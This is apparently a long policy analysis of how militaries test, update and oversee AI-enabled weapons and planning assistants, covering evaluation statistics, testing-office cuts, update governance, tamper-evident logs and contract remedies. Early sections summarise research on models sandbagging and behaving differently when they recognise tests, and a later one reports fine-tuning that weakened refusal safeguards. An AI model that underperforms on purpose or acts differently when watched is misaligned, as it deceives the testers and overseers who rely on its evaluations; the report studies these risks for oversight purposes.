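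A model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Changing the models' instructions often failed to bring out their full ability. Further training consistently did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

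The result on training is the most useful one for a military buyer. Testers who can only send questions to a supplier's cloud service will have trouble determining what a model can't do. They have a much better chance if they can train a copy of the model. The buyer has to negotiate that access before signing the contract.

Models can also often tell a test from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. The best current models are well ahead of the ones in that experiment, so they may do better.

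There is evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models' reasoning also referred more often to the possibility of a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

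These experiments undermine the zero-failure rule's assumption that trials sample the same behaviour as real use. None of them involved military tasks, and they don't show that models in service are hiding dangerous abilities. But a model could pass 2,995 trials that are obviously tests and behave differently on the next real request. Testers can reduce this risk by copying the format, length and clutter of real military work, and by checking a sample of the model's outputs after it enters service.

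Researchers with access to a model's internal workings may also be able to stop it from behaving differently in tests. In another 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it classified its situation as a test. They then altered its internal activity during the test, which made it write as it would in real use. The result is promising, but they had created the behaviour themselves and so knew what to look for.

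The Pentagon's manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature, so it would not cover a planning assistant built on a commercial language model. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as the X-62A's programs did. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it would normally cover the munition's image recogniser. Testers have a separate guide for trials during development, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

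### Who does the testing

The military service that buys a weapon runs most of its tests. The programme office and the supplier run the development trials, and the service's operational test agency then tries the weapon under realistic conditions. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a US watchdog group, says this later stage is meant to find out whether a weapon is useful in combat, beyond meeting its specifications. This stage is also the best chance to see whether a capability ceiling holds when tired soldiers use the weapon against people trying to defeat it.

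The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these trials for the programmes on its list. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. It reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so it doesn't depend on the service that wants the weapon. It could object, for example, if the army had tested the munition by flying 3,000 passes over the same 30 lorries.

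The office now has far fewer people to do this. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that the office's redundant and non-essential functions slowed the deployment of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, lists authorised civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare section, which would probably oversee an army munition, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

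Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross gave a higher starting figure in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Citing the same audit, they wrote that authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30. The sources seem to use different baselines, but each describes a cut of more than half. Only the audit's table shows a partial recovery by January 2026.

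The auditors found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee programmes. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields where they lacked expertise. They also thought weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Stopping work on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though the auditors attribute this to several factors.

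Many new weapons use a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. The Pentagon's manual still applies to AI-enabled weapons on this route, and the army's test agency would still run trials, but DOT&E does not oversee the trials for about six in seven of these programmes. Some DOT&E staff told the auditors that the services could use the faster route to avoid certain tests.

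The office's funding may shrink as well. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's research budget for fiscal 2027, requests $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation, about a third of the $336.1 million that Congress enacted for 2026. Congress has resisted before, enacting about $18 million more for 2026 than the White House had requested, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. The story also reported that the negotiators expressed concern about the staff cuts. The defence authorisation law for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

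These cuts come as AI makes testing more demanding. Checking the munition's target limit alone takes almost 3,000 varied encounters, data that the supplier hasn't seen, and people who know how to fool an image recogniser. A small office can oversee that work for a few weapons, but probably not for most of the 173 programmes on its list. Outsiders are also less able to judge the results, because DOT&E has removed its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

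In its June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House instead gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The deadline was October 3. Two senior White House officials review the methods, which are to be published only "where appropriate". A supplier may therefore have to meet test standards that it can read only with a security clearance, or cannot read at all.

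Standard methods could help a lot with general-purpose models, which the Pentagon's manual leaves out. But whoever writes these methods will need to refine the memorandum's definitions. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is desirable in a translation program, but a munition should stop performing outside its permitted area, so a test that gave it credit for still finding targets there would reward what the ceiling forbids.

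The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it" and calls for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. The memorandum asks for a plan that includes such a range for AI, subject to funding from Congress.

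## What happens to an approval when the software learns or is updated?

A trial produces evidence about the version tested. If the radar-hunting munition gets through 2,995 encounters without a wrong attack and its supplier then retrains the image recogniser, the army has good evidence about the old version rather than the one it now uses. The approval may still be formally valid, because Directive 3000.09 calls for a new senior review only after a substantial change, and lawyers disagree about when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. How much of the evidence still applies depends on what changed.

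### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Who makes it | Use in fielded military systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during operation | A munition adjusts its own recogniser in flight | Nobody in particular | No publicly known case in a weapon's target recogniser |
| Retraining between missions | Engineers add new images and load a new version | The supplier or military engineers | Established, for example in Ukraine's drones and the US Navy's mine hunting |
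| Replacing the underlying model | A planning assistant moves to a newer language model | The supplier or the office that runs the service | Normal for commercial language models |
| Changing prompts, data or tools | The assistant gets new instructions, a new database or a link to drone controls | Often a local administrator | Probably common, but rarely announced |

Learning during operation is the hardest kind of change to approve, because every munition could be running a different version of the software by the end of its flight. It is also difficult to do well in a weapon, because nobody is on board to correct errors. A recogniser that labels a lorry as a radar vehicle could train on that wrong label.

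Retraining between missions is much more common. Many Ukrainian attack drones have software that keeps following a target after an operator locks on to it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link near the end of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found in a 2025 study that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so they can retrain them quickly. They need to because Russian jamming and camouflage can change within weeks. Ukraine has no public schedule for these updates.

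The US Navy's Project AMMO retrains the software that underwater drones use to recognise mines. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, reported that the project cut the time for an update from about six months to a few days. These drones look for mines and do not choose targets to attack, so a bad update is less dangerous than it would be in a munition that does.

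Replacing the underlying model mostly affects general-purpose AI. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service gives staff access to commercial models, whose developers release new versions several times a year. Politics can also force a replacement. Claude was running inside Palantir's software on classified networks when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Any office that switched to another supplier's model could no longer rely on its tests of Claude.

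A more capable model can also invalidate a limit. Suppose officials approved a planning assistant partly because it couldn't turn raw sensor data into a strike plan. If its successor can, that reason for the approval no longer holds, even if the successor makes fewer mistakes at everything else.

Changes to prompts, data and tools are the easiest to miss because the model stays the same. According to slides on testing AI from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-funded information centre, small and sometimes undetectable changes in a system's inputs can alter its outputs. A new connection matters even more, because an assistant that could only write reports can command drones once an administrator links it to their control software. The approved baseline for such a system therefore has to include its standing instructions, databases and list of permitted tools, as well as the model.

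### Why a small change can alter behaviour elsewhere

In ordinary software, engineers can often change one function without affecting the others. But training a neural network adjusts a large set of numbers that it uses for everything it recognises, so training it on new pictures of radar vehicles in snow can also affect how it classifies civilian lorries in summer.

An update can raise a recogniser's average score and still make the weapon worse. Suppose the old recogniser misclassifies 300 of 10,000 test images and the new one misclassifies 250. The supplier can truthfully report that accuracy rose from 97% to 97.5%. But the update may have corrected 150 old mistakes and introduced 100 new ones, and those 100 could all be civilian lorries that the munition would now attack.

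Experiments on language models have measured similar side effects on safeguards. In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on one narrow programming task. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original gave practically none. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The following month, Microsoft researchers reported that they had weakened safeguards in 15 models with a very small amount of further training designed to do so. In one model, compliance with harmful requests rose from 13% to 93%, including in categories that the training had not covered.

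These experiments used training data chosen because it was harmful or likely to cause trouble, so the percentages don't predict what a routine military update would do. The experiments also didn't test image recognisers. But they show that a safeguard can fail in an area that nobody meant to change. A military that trains a commercial model on its own documents should therefore test again whether the model refuses the requests it should, even if the documents have nothing to do with weapons. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could largely restore a model that narrow training had damaged.

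The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". After retraining, scenarios that testers covered with the old version are partly untested again.

### The cost of starting again every month

Suppose the munition's supplier sends an update every month, and the army repeats all 2,995 encounters each time to rule out a wrong-attack rate of 1 in 1,000. The army would then need 35,940 clean encounters a year. At 20 a day, testing one update takes about 150 days, during which the supplier sends five more. Testing a year's updates takes almost five years.

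The army could fly about 100 encounters a day instead, perhaps by using five test ranges. It would then finish each test just as the next update arrived, so its units would always be a month behind. Any wrong attack during the trials would add further delay.

An army could also update the software less often, but that has its own risks. If the enemy starts putting decoy radars on civilian lorries, a weapon using the old recogniser may attack those lorries until the new one arrives. An army that refuses all updates to protect its test results could end up with a weapon that is less safe than the one it tested.

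### When earlier results still count

The army doesn't have to repeat every proof and test after an update if it can show which parts of the munition stayed the same. If the separate interlock is unchanged, the mathematical proof about its code is still valid, and so are most of the test results for the limits it enforces.

Testers still have to check how the new recogniser affects the rest of the munition. If it has to be 100 metres closer to a vehicle than the old one did to recognise it, the operator of a munition flying at 50 metres per second has two seconds less to decide. That would reduce a 16-second window to 14, below the required minimum of 15, even though nobody has changed the interlock or the display.

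For the recogniser itself, testers can use regression tests, which check whether a new version has lost something the old one did correctly. They can run both versions on the same recordings and look for lorries that only the new one would attack. The result is useful because of a simple inequality:

*new breach rate ≤ old breach rate + rate of newly introduced breaches*

To leave room for later changes, the army first needs a stricter result for the original munition. The army could fly 5,990 clean encounters instead of 2,995, which would rule out a breach rate of 1 in 2,000. For each update, testers would replay 5,990 recorded encounters. If the new version introduces no wrong attacks, they can rule out a rate of new breaches above 1 in 2,000. Together, the two results would show with at least 90% confidence that the total breach rate is below 1 in 1,000.

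Replays need no aircraft and can run overnight, but the recorded images don't change with the munition's movements. If the new version would have turned towards a lorry earlier, its camera would have seen images that are not in the recording. Testers should therefore also fly some encounters in the conditions that the update was meant to affect. In snow, for example, 299 encounters without an error would rule out an error rate above 1 in 100. Those flights would take 15 days per update and total 3,588 encounters a year instead of 35,940.

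This calculation works only if the recordings resemble the war and the supplier has never seen them. If the supplier learns each month which recordings caused trouble, it will gradually tune the recogniser to the test. The army therefore needs a steady supply of new recordings, and people to label them.

Testers should also compare every update with the version tested in the original trials, because small losses can accumulate if they compare it only with last month's version. If a munition started at 1 wrong attack in 2,000 encounters and each of 12 monthly updates added 1 more, its rate after a year would be 13 in 2,000, or about 1 in 154, even though every monthly comparison had looked acceptable.

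Directive 3000.09 is compatible with this approach. The Department of Defense calls for tests after a change to use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, and it doesn't require the programme to repeat every original trial. The autonomous systems guidebook also recommends iterative testing in which evidence accumulates over time.

### Five ways to manage the changes

The army could limit its approval to a frozen version of the software by recording that version's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the recogniser produces a different fingerprint, so the interlock could keep the fuze unarmed if the installed version doesn't match. This works well for a munition, even without a radio link, and it would stop a unit from quietly loading untested software.

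A hash identifies a file but can't measure how well the file works or detect a change in the enemy's tactics. When a model runs on a supplier's computers, the military usually can't calculate the hash itself and has to trust the supplier's report. A contract can require the supplier to keep the approved version available, which matters because commercial services regularly retire old models.

US medical device law offers a precedent for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

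A plan for the munition might allow retraining on new images of vehicles already on the target list. It would forbid new vehicle types and set the pass marks for the replays and flights. One new wrong attack in the replays would send the update back for a full review. This seems the most promising of the five mechanisms, because the army would decide what counts as a substantial change before anyone is under pressure to ship a particular update.

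The comparison with medical devices is weakened by two differences. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer, while a weapons programme might judge for itself whether it had followed its plan. Enemies also force changes that no plan anticipated, and those are often the most urgent. A plan can cover routine retraining, but the army would still need a faster version of the full review for unanticipated changes.

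Technology companies often use staged release with rollback, which means giving an update to a few users first and restoring the old version if something goes wrong. This is sensible for a planning assistant that drafts reports. But the first users of the updated munition would be firing live weapons, and restoring the old software can't undo a strike.

A small first release is also likely to miss rare faults. Suppose 50 updated munitions each encounter one look-alike. The chance of seeing at least one wrong attack is over 99% if the breach rate is 1 in 10, about 39% if it is 1 in 100, and about 5% if it is 1 in 1,000. A better first step would be to install the new recogniser on unarmed reconnaissance drones and record what it would have attacked. The ability to roll back an update is still worth having, although the enemy may have learned to fool the old version.

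Under continuous authorisation, officials can let a system keep running while automated tests and monitoring show that it still meets its requirements, instead of giving permission once. The method comes from cybersecurity and suits software that is always connected. It suits a munition less well, since jamming can cut off its reports and a successful strike destroys its records. Monitoring that receives data only from flights with a working link could miss the failures that matter most.

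**An approval could expire** after 90 days or after a set number of updates. Of the five options, only this one forces a new review when the battlefield has changed but the software hasn't. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a Pentagon toolkit for responsible AI, similarly recommends setting conditions under which a whole system is automatically retired.

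Letting approvals expire is risky if it disables a weapon during a battle, and officials who expect that may renew approvals without checking anything. The army could reduce the risk by letting only the approval for autonomous mode expire. The weapon would still work, but an operator would have to approve each target.

### The 30-day target

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for much faster updates than these tests allow. It directs the Department of War's chief digital and AI officer to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be deployed "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying future models. It also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding.

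The target applies to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, and doesn't require a new recogniser in every munition within a month. An office could apparently also keep an older model for a sensitive task while other staff get the new one, but it would have to defend the delay because the memo rules out "working off models that are months or years old".

There are good reasons to update quickly. A new model may follow instructions better or resist attacks that work on the old one, and an adversary may already be using a comparable model. The memo goes further and instructs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". This is hard to defend as a general rule because the harm from a month's delay or from an error depends on the use, and the rule treats a tool that summarises maintenance records the same as one that ranks targets.

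Thirty days may be enough for some tests of a language model, since the trials can run automatically. It takes longer to find out how officers use the new model, whether they notice its mistakes, and whether the old questions still test anything useful.

Current procedures already take longer than the target, even without an examination of such behaviour. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that an authority to operate, the cybersecurity permission to run software on a military network, routinely takes three to six months or longer. In the army, permission for the office network doesn't automatically cover computers in the field. The services also don't formally recognise each other's test results, so the navy might have to evaluate a maintenance model from scratch even if the air force had already certified it for a similar job.

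Courtney, a navy officer, proposes a tiered certification that other services would accept. That would remove a lot of duplicated work, but each service would still need to test the model in its own conditions. If the army retrains a navy model on its own data, it creates a new version that the navy's certificate doesn't cover.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, ask whether existing buying procedures can keep pace with evolving models. The answer probably differs for the two kinds of product. A planning assistant that only drafts text can meet a 30-day schedule with automated tests and a quick way to restore the old version. For the munition, the replays and 299 flights would take half the month even if the update passes.

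### Section 1533 and its deadlines

Congress has ordered a common way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, but on a much slower schedule. The provision in the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), required a team led by the chief digital and AI officer to be in place by June 1, 2026. The team must finish a standard assessment framework by June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must complete its assessments of all major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

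Almost seventeen 30-day periods separate the January memo from the deadline for the framework. A model could therefore enter service, be replaced and be withdrawn before the Pentagon had an agreed method for assessing it. An assessment completed in December 2027 could also be out of date within weeks if the supplier released a new version.

The law partly covers such changes by requiring the framework to include test procedures, performance standards, documentation requirements and "time periods for validating" models. The team could use the last of these to set expiry dates for approvals, or to require a new assessment whenever a supplier replaces a model. Congress did not specify either, and it set no performance thresholds.

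Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, think fixed thresholds in a law might soon have become outdated, but they worry that the long deadlines could undermine the team's purpose. They note that President Trump's June memorandum gave agencies only 120 days to revise their buying procedures for "rapid onboarding" of advanced models, and they found it unclear how that review would fit with the guidelines the team has to write. If agencies settle their procedures first, the team may have to adapt its assessment to a buying process built for speed.

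The assessment requirement also leaves out systems with few users. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A targeting assistant for 40 analysts would fall below the threshold, while a widely used personnel tool could exceed it. The requirement might not cover the munition either, depending on whether the Pentagon counts its operators as users of an AI system.

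### The September 2026 instruction

A newer policy, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), has more immediate effect. The instruction took effect on September 8 and covers software throughout its life, from embedded programs to cloud services. It describes testing and security checks as "continuous activities, not final gates", and it requires several of the mechanisms above, including ways to roll back or recover software and a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody. Officials who authorise software must accept standard evidence from other parts of the department to avoid repeating assessments, which answers part of Courtney's complaint.

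For every AI-enabled capability, the department's offices must define measurable benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in operation. Presumably, an updated model needs the same check before it replaces the old one. However, the instruction sets no pass marks and does not specify what happens if a deployed model starts to miss its benchmark. A programme should set the pass marks and the response to a missed benchmark in its own plan, including who must switch the system off.

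The rules on AI-written code are more specific. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for safety or security, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that developers remain accountable for such code. An engineer must therefore approve any change an AI model makes to the munition's interlock. This helps protect the one component whose test results are supposed to carry over from version to version.

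But the rule applies to changes in code. When engineers retrain the recogniser, the important change is in its learned numbers, which nobody can review line by line. The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used "to generate or test software". This clearly covers an AI coding assistant but may not cover the recogniser inside the munition, so the army should require the same record for the recogniser in the contract.

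Congress may add rules for such updates. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's proposals from May 2026. One would write the 30-day objective into law for AI platforms shared across the department, require a registry of each system's versions and performance, and keep existing test requirements in force. Another would order the Pentagon to set procedures for rapidly fielding systems after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context", and timelines for reviewing approved systems again. That list covers all four kinds of change, but the Pentagon would decide which changes are material.

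## Who can detect a breach, and what can they do about it?

An army has bought a planning assistant built on a commercial language model. The contract forbids letting the model send targets to weapons without an officer's approval, and the version in service has passed its tests. During a battle, one unit connects the assistant directly to its drones. If the strikes hit enemy vehicles, outsiders will see nothing wrong, and the army's own records may be the only evidence of the breach.

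### What each party can see

The table shows what each party could normally see under four ways of running a model, unless a contract or agreement gives it more access.

| Where the model runs | Supplier | Military tester | Commander | Legislature | Ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud | Requests and answers, if its staff have clearance | Answers to test questions, but not the model itself | The unit's own requests | What the department or supplier reports | Little, unless it uses the same service |
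| Classified network | What the government passes on | The installed version and the local logs | The unit's own requests and logs | What the department reports, including in secret briefings | What a sharing agreement covers |
| Another contractor's product | What the contractor passes on | The whole product, perhaps without details of the model inside | The product's screen and warnings | The main contract, perhaps without the subcontracts | The same product, if it buys one |
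| Drone without a link | Nothing, unless the military shares recovered data | Test flights in full, combat flights only from what survives | Launch orders, last signals and the damage | The results of any investigation | The damage, and tracks from its own sensors |

The best public evidence about a model on military systems comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that the government did not dispute. After Anthropic hands its model, Claude, to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no access to the model and can't read users' requests, change the model or shut it down. The military version has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company's ban on certain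 military uses was therefore purely contractual.

The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version without Anthropic's supervision. This is a reasonable way to catch a supplier's mistakes, but it leaves the government as the main party able to detect its own breaches.

A supplier that can't see the logs has to ask questions if it suspects a breach, and Anthropic was treated as a threat for doing so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company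 had no objection to that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, still cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic would disable its software.

Commanders see more, but mainly within their own units, and they may be the ones breaking the rule. If the model is inside another contractor's product, they may not know which model produced a suggestion, or that its developer had set any limits.

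Legislators can demand documents and cut funding, but they need to know what to ask for. One of the laws that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used against Anthropic required him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered. The California court found that he sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any such measures. If a department can leave out information that a statute requires, Congress is unlikely to hear about a breach that no law requires anyone to report.

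Allies have even less evidence of a breach. If an ally shares a vehicle's location on the condition that a person approves the strike, it can later confirm that the vehicle was destroyed, but the wreck looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. The ally would need a right to see the approval records.

When a drone has no link, the evidence of a breach depends on which limit it broke. Investigators can compare the radar-hunting munition's impact point with its permitted area, and the wreckage may show what it hit. They can't reconstruct what its camera saw if the explosion destroyed the recording. The launcher should therefore keep a copy of the munition's boundary, time limit, target list and software version, and record everything the munition transmits before the link fails.

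### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI says it can see much more of how its model is used than Anthropic could. Under its February 2026 agreement, the company keeps its model in the cloud, runs its own classifiers and involves security-cleared staff. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as ordinary planning or a possible attempt to direct a weapon. OpenAI says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman considers these safeguards potentially the most meaningful protection available, because they could stop a forbidden use as it happens.

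They also need people to examine the alerts. If users sent a million requests a month and 50 broke the rules, a classifier that caught 90% of breaches and wrongly flagged 1% of proper requests would produce 45 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Checking them all at five minutes each would keep five people busy full time. These figures are hypothetical because OpenAI hasn't published its error rates, how many cleared staff it has or how much of the military's traffic those staff can read.

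Some breaches don't show in the text. A request to rank 50 vehicles by the threat they pose looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or a program will send it straight to a drone. Timing may give a clue, because if an account sends a request every two seconds all night, a person probably isn't reading the answers. But if a unit uses the assistant normally and removes the officer only from the last step, OpenAI may see nothing unusual. OpenAI's ban on intentional domestic surveillance is also hard to monitor because analysts rarely write down their intentions.

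Even if OpenAI notices a breach, it may not be free to act on it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He also hoped the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman takes this to mean that the government tolerates the safeguards but isn't bound by them. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling or degrading a system, which makes that tolerance less certain.

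### What a log can prove

A useful log for the planning assistant would record who made each request, the model's version, its answer, what the officer decided and when the order left the system. The last two items matter most because, without them, an investigator can see that the model suggested a target but not whether anyone approved it.

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident by storing in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry. If somebody rewrites entry 400, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. A person who controls the entire log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint.

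The military could solve part of the secrecy problem by keeping the classified log entries and sending the supplier only a cryptographic fingerprint of them every hour. If a dispute arose, a cleared judge or auditor could open the log and check it against the supplier's fingerprints. The supplier would learn nothing about the operations but would know that nobody had altered the evidence.

A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete or wrong. It won't include requests sent to a second copy of the model on another network, and it can't show whether an officer thought before approving a target. A drone's log will also record any false position from its navigation system.

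Auditors also have to read the requests. If they pick 10,000 of the month's million at random, they have only about a 40% chance of including any of the 50 breaches. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 58,000. Checking the classifier's 10,000 alerts would find 45 breaches for much less work, but would miss the kinds of breach that the classifier doesn't recognise. Auditors should therefore check both the alerts and a random sample, starting with any orders that reached a weapon without a matching approval.

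### When the supplier breaks the limit

Suppose instead that the system itself is at fault, and the radar-hunting munition sometimes leaves its permitted area. Under a standard US contract, the army can reject munitions that don't meet the specification, withhold payment for them, and demand repairs or replacements. If the supplier doesn't fix the problem, the army can terminate the contract for default and generally charge the supplier the extra cost of buying elsewhere.

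The army's position weakens once it accepts delivery. The usual inspection clause makes acceptance final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes that amount to fraud. A boundary failure that a simple flight test would have revealed may not count as hidden. Rare recognition errors are more likely to count, but the supplier can reply that the munition passed the agreed test. To avoid this argument, the contract could warrant the error rate in service and give the army a right to replacements if later data show that the rate exceeds the limit.

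The strongest financial remedy is the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who makes a false claim for federal money knowingly, including with reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, which gives the supplier's engineers a reason to report faked test results.

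An honest supplier whose munition turns out worse than expected hasn't committed fraud. For a false statement to count as fraud, it must also be material, meaning important to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays despite knowing that a requirement was violated, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An official who waives a failed boundary test to meet a delivery date may therefore weaken a later fraud case about that boundary.

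Under an other transaction agreement, the usual rights to inspect, reject and terminate depend on what the parties negotiated, although the fraud law still applies. With a general-purpose model, the first difficulty is showing a breach. If the contract promises only access to the supplier's latest model, an army that finds that the model ranks targets too readily may have no specification to enforce.

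### When the government breaks the limit

A supplier has much weaker remedies if the government uses a good product in a forbidden way. Under standard contracts, the Contract Disputes Act governs disputes. Tillipman explains that the supplier must typically keep working and seek relief later, usually money. It first submits its claim to the contracting officer, who works for the government, and can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. A decision may come years after the disputed use. Courts generally don't order the federal government to keep a contractual promise.

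Other transaction agreements fall outside that law, so the parties can write in similar procedures, a faster process or almost nothing. If the Pentagon uses a model through a contractor's platform, as it did with Claude, the developer may have a contract only with the contractor. The developer might be able to sue the contractor for letting a customer break the usage policy but have no contract claim against the Pentagon.

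Proving a loss would be difficult too. If the Pentagon paid the full price and then used a model for mass surveillance, the supplier might not have lost any money that a court would recognise. The harm would fall on the people under surveillance, who aren't parties to the contract. Secrecy can also block a case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because deciding the claims would have exposed state secrets.

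A supplier can negotiate better terms before it signs. The contract could require the military to report suspected breaches within a fixed time, pause the disputed use until a named senior official rules on it, and give an arbitrator with security clearance access to the logs. It could also set a payment for each breach, so the supplier wouldn't have to prove its loss. The Pentagon would probably resist a pause during combat, but it has less reason to object to pausing the analysis of Americans' data at headquarters.

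### Is withdrawing the product a remedy?

A supplier with no good claim for money might threaten to end the contract. OpenAI has said it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. The immediate effect of ending a contract depends on where the model runs. OpenAI can cut off access to its own cloud, but Anthropic could only tell the Pentagon to stop using a copy that would keep working.

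Withdrawal also comes after the breach and ends every use at once. To stop one unit from sending unapproved targets to its drones, the supplier would have to take the assistant away from the staff who use it to schedule repairs. Because withdrawal would disrupt permitted work, the threat is less believable when the breach is small.

The government might not let a valuable supplier leave. Tillipman cites a March Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth had already threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. On February 27, President Trump ordered a six-month phase-out and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. Amodei had repeatedly offered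 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the company wasn't threatening to leave troops without a working system.

A supplier has more leverage over the next version. Old models lose value quickly, and a military that wants the latest one needs the developer's cooperation. The threat of withholding it may discourage a breach, though carrying out the threat can't undo one. Competition reduces this leverage, and Altman expected at least one rival to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. The threat therefore works best for a supplier that would be hard to replace.

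### The two designations of March 2026

The Anthropic case shows what can happen when a supplier refuses to give up its limits, in this case on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It doesn't involve a proven breach of contract by either side.

The Pentagon could have bought another model. Instead, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received a letter on March 4 but did not see the underlying determination until March 19.

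| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
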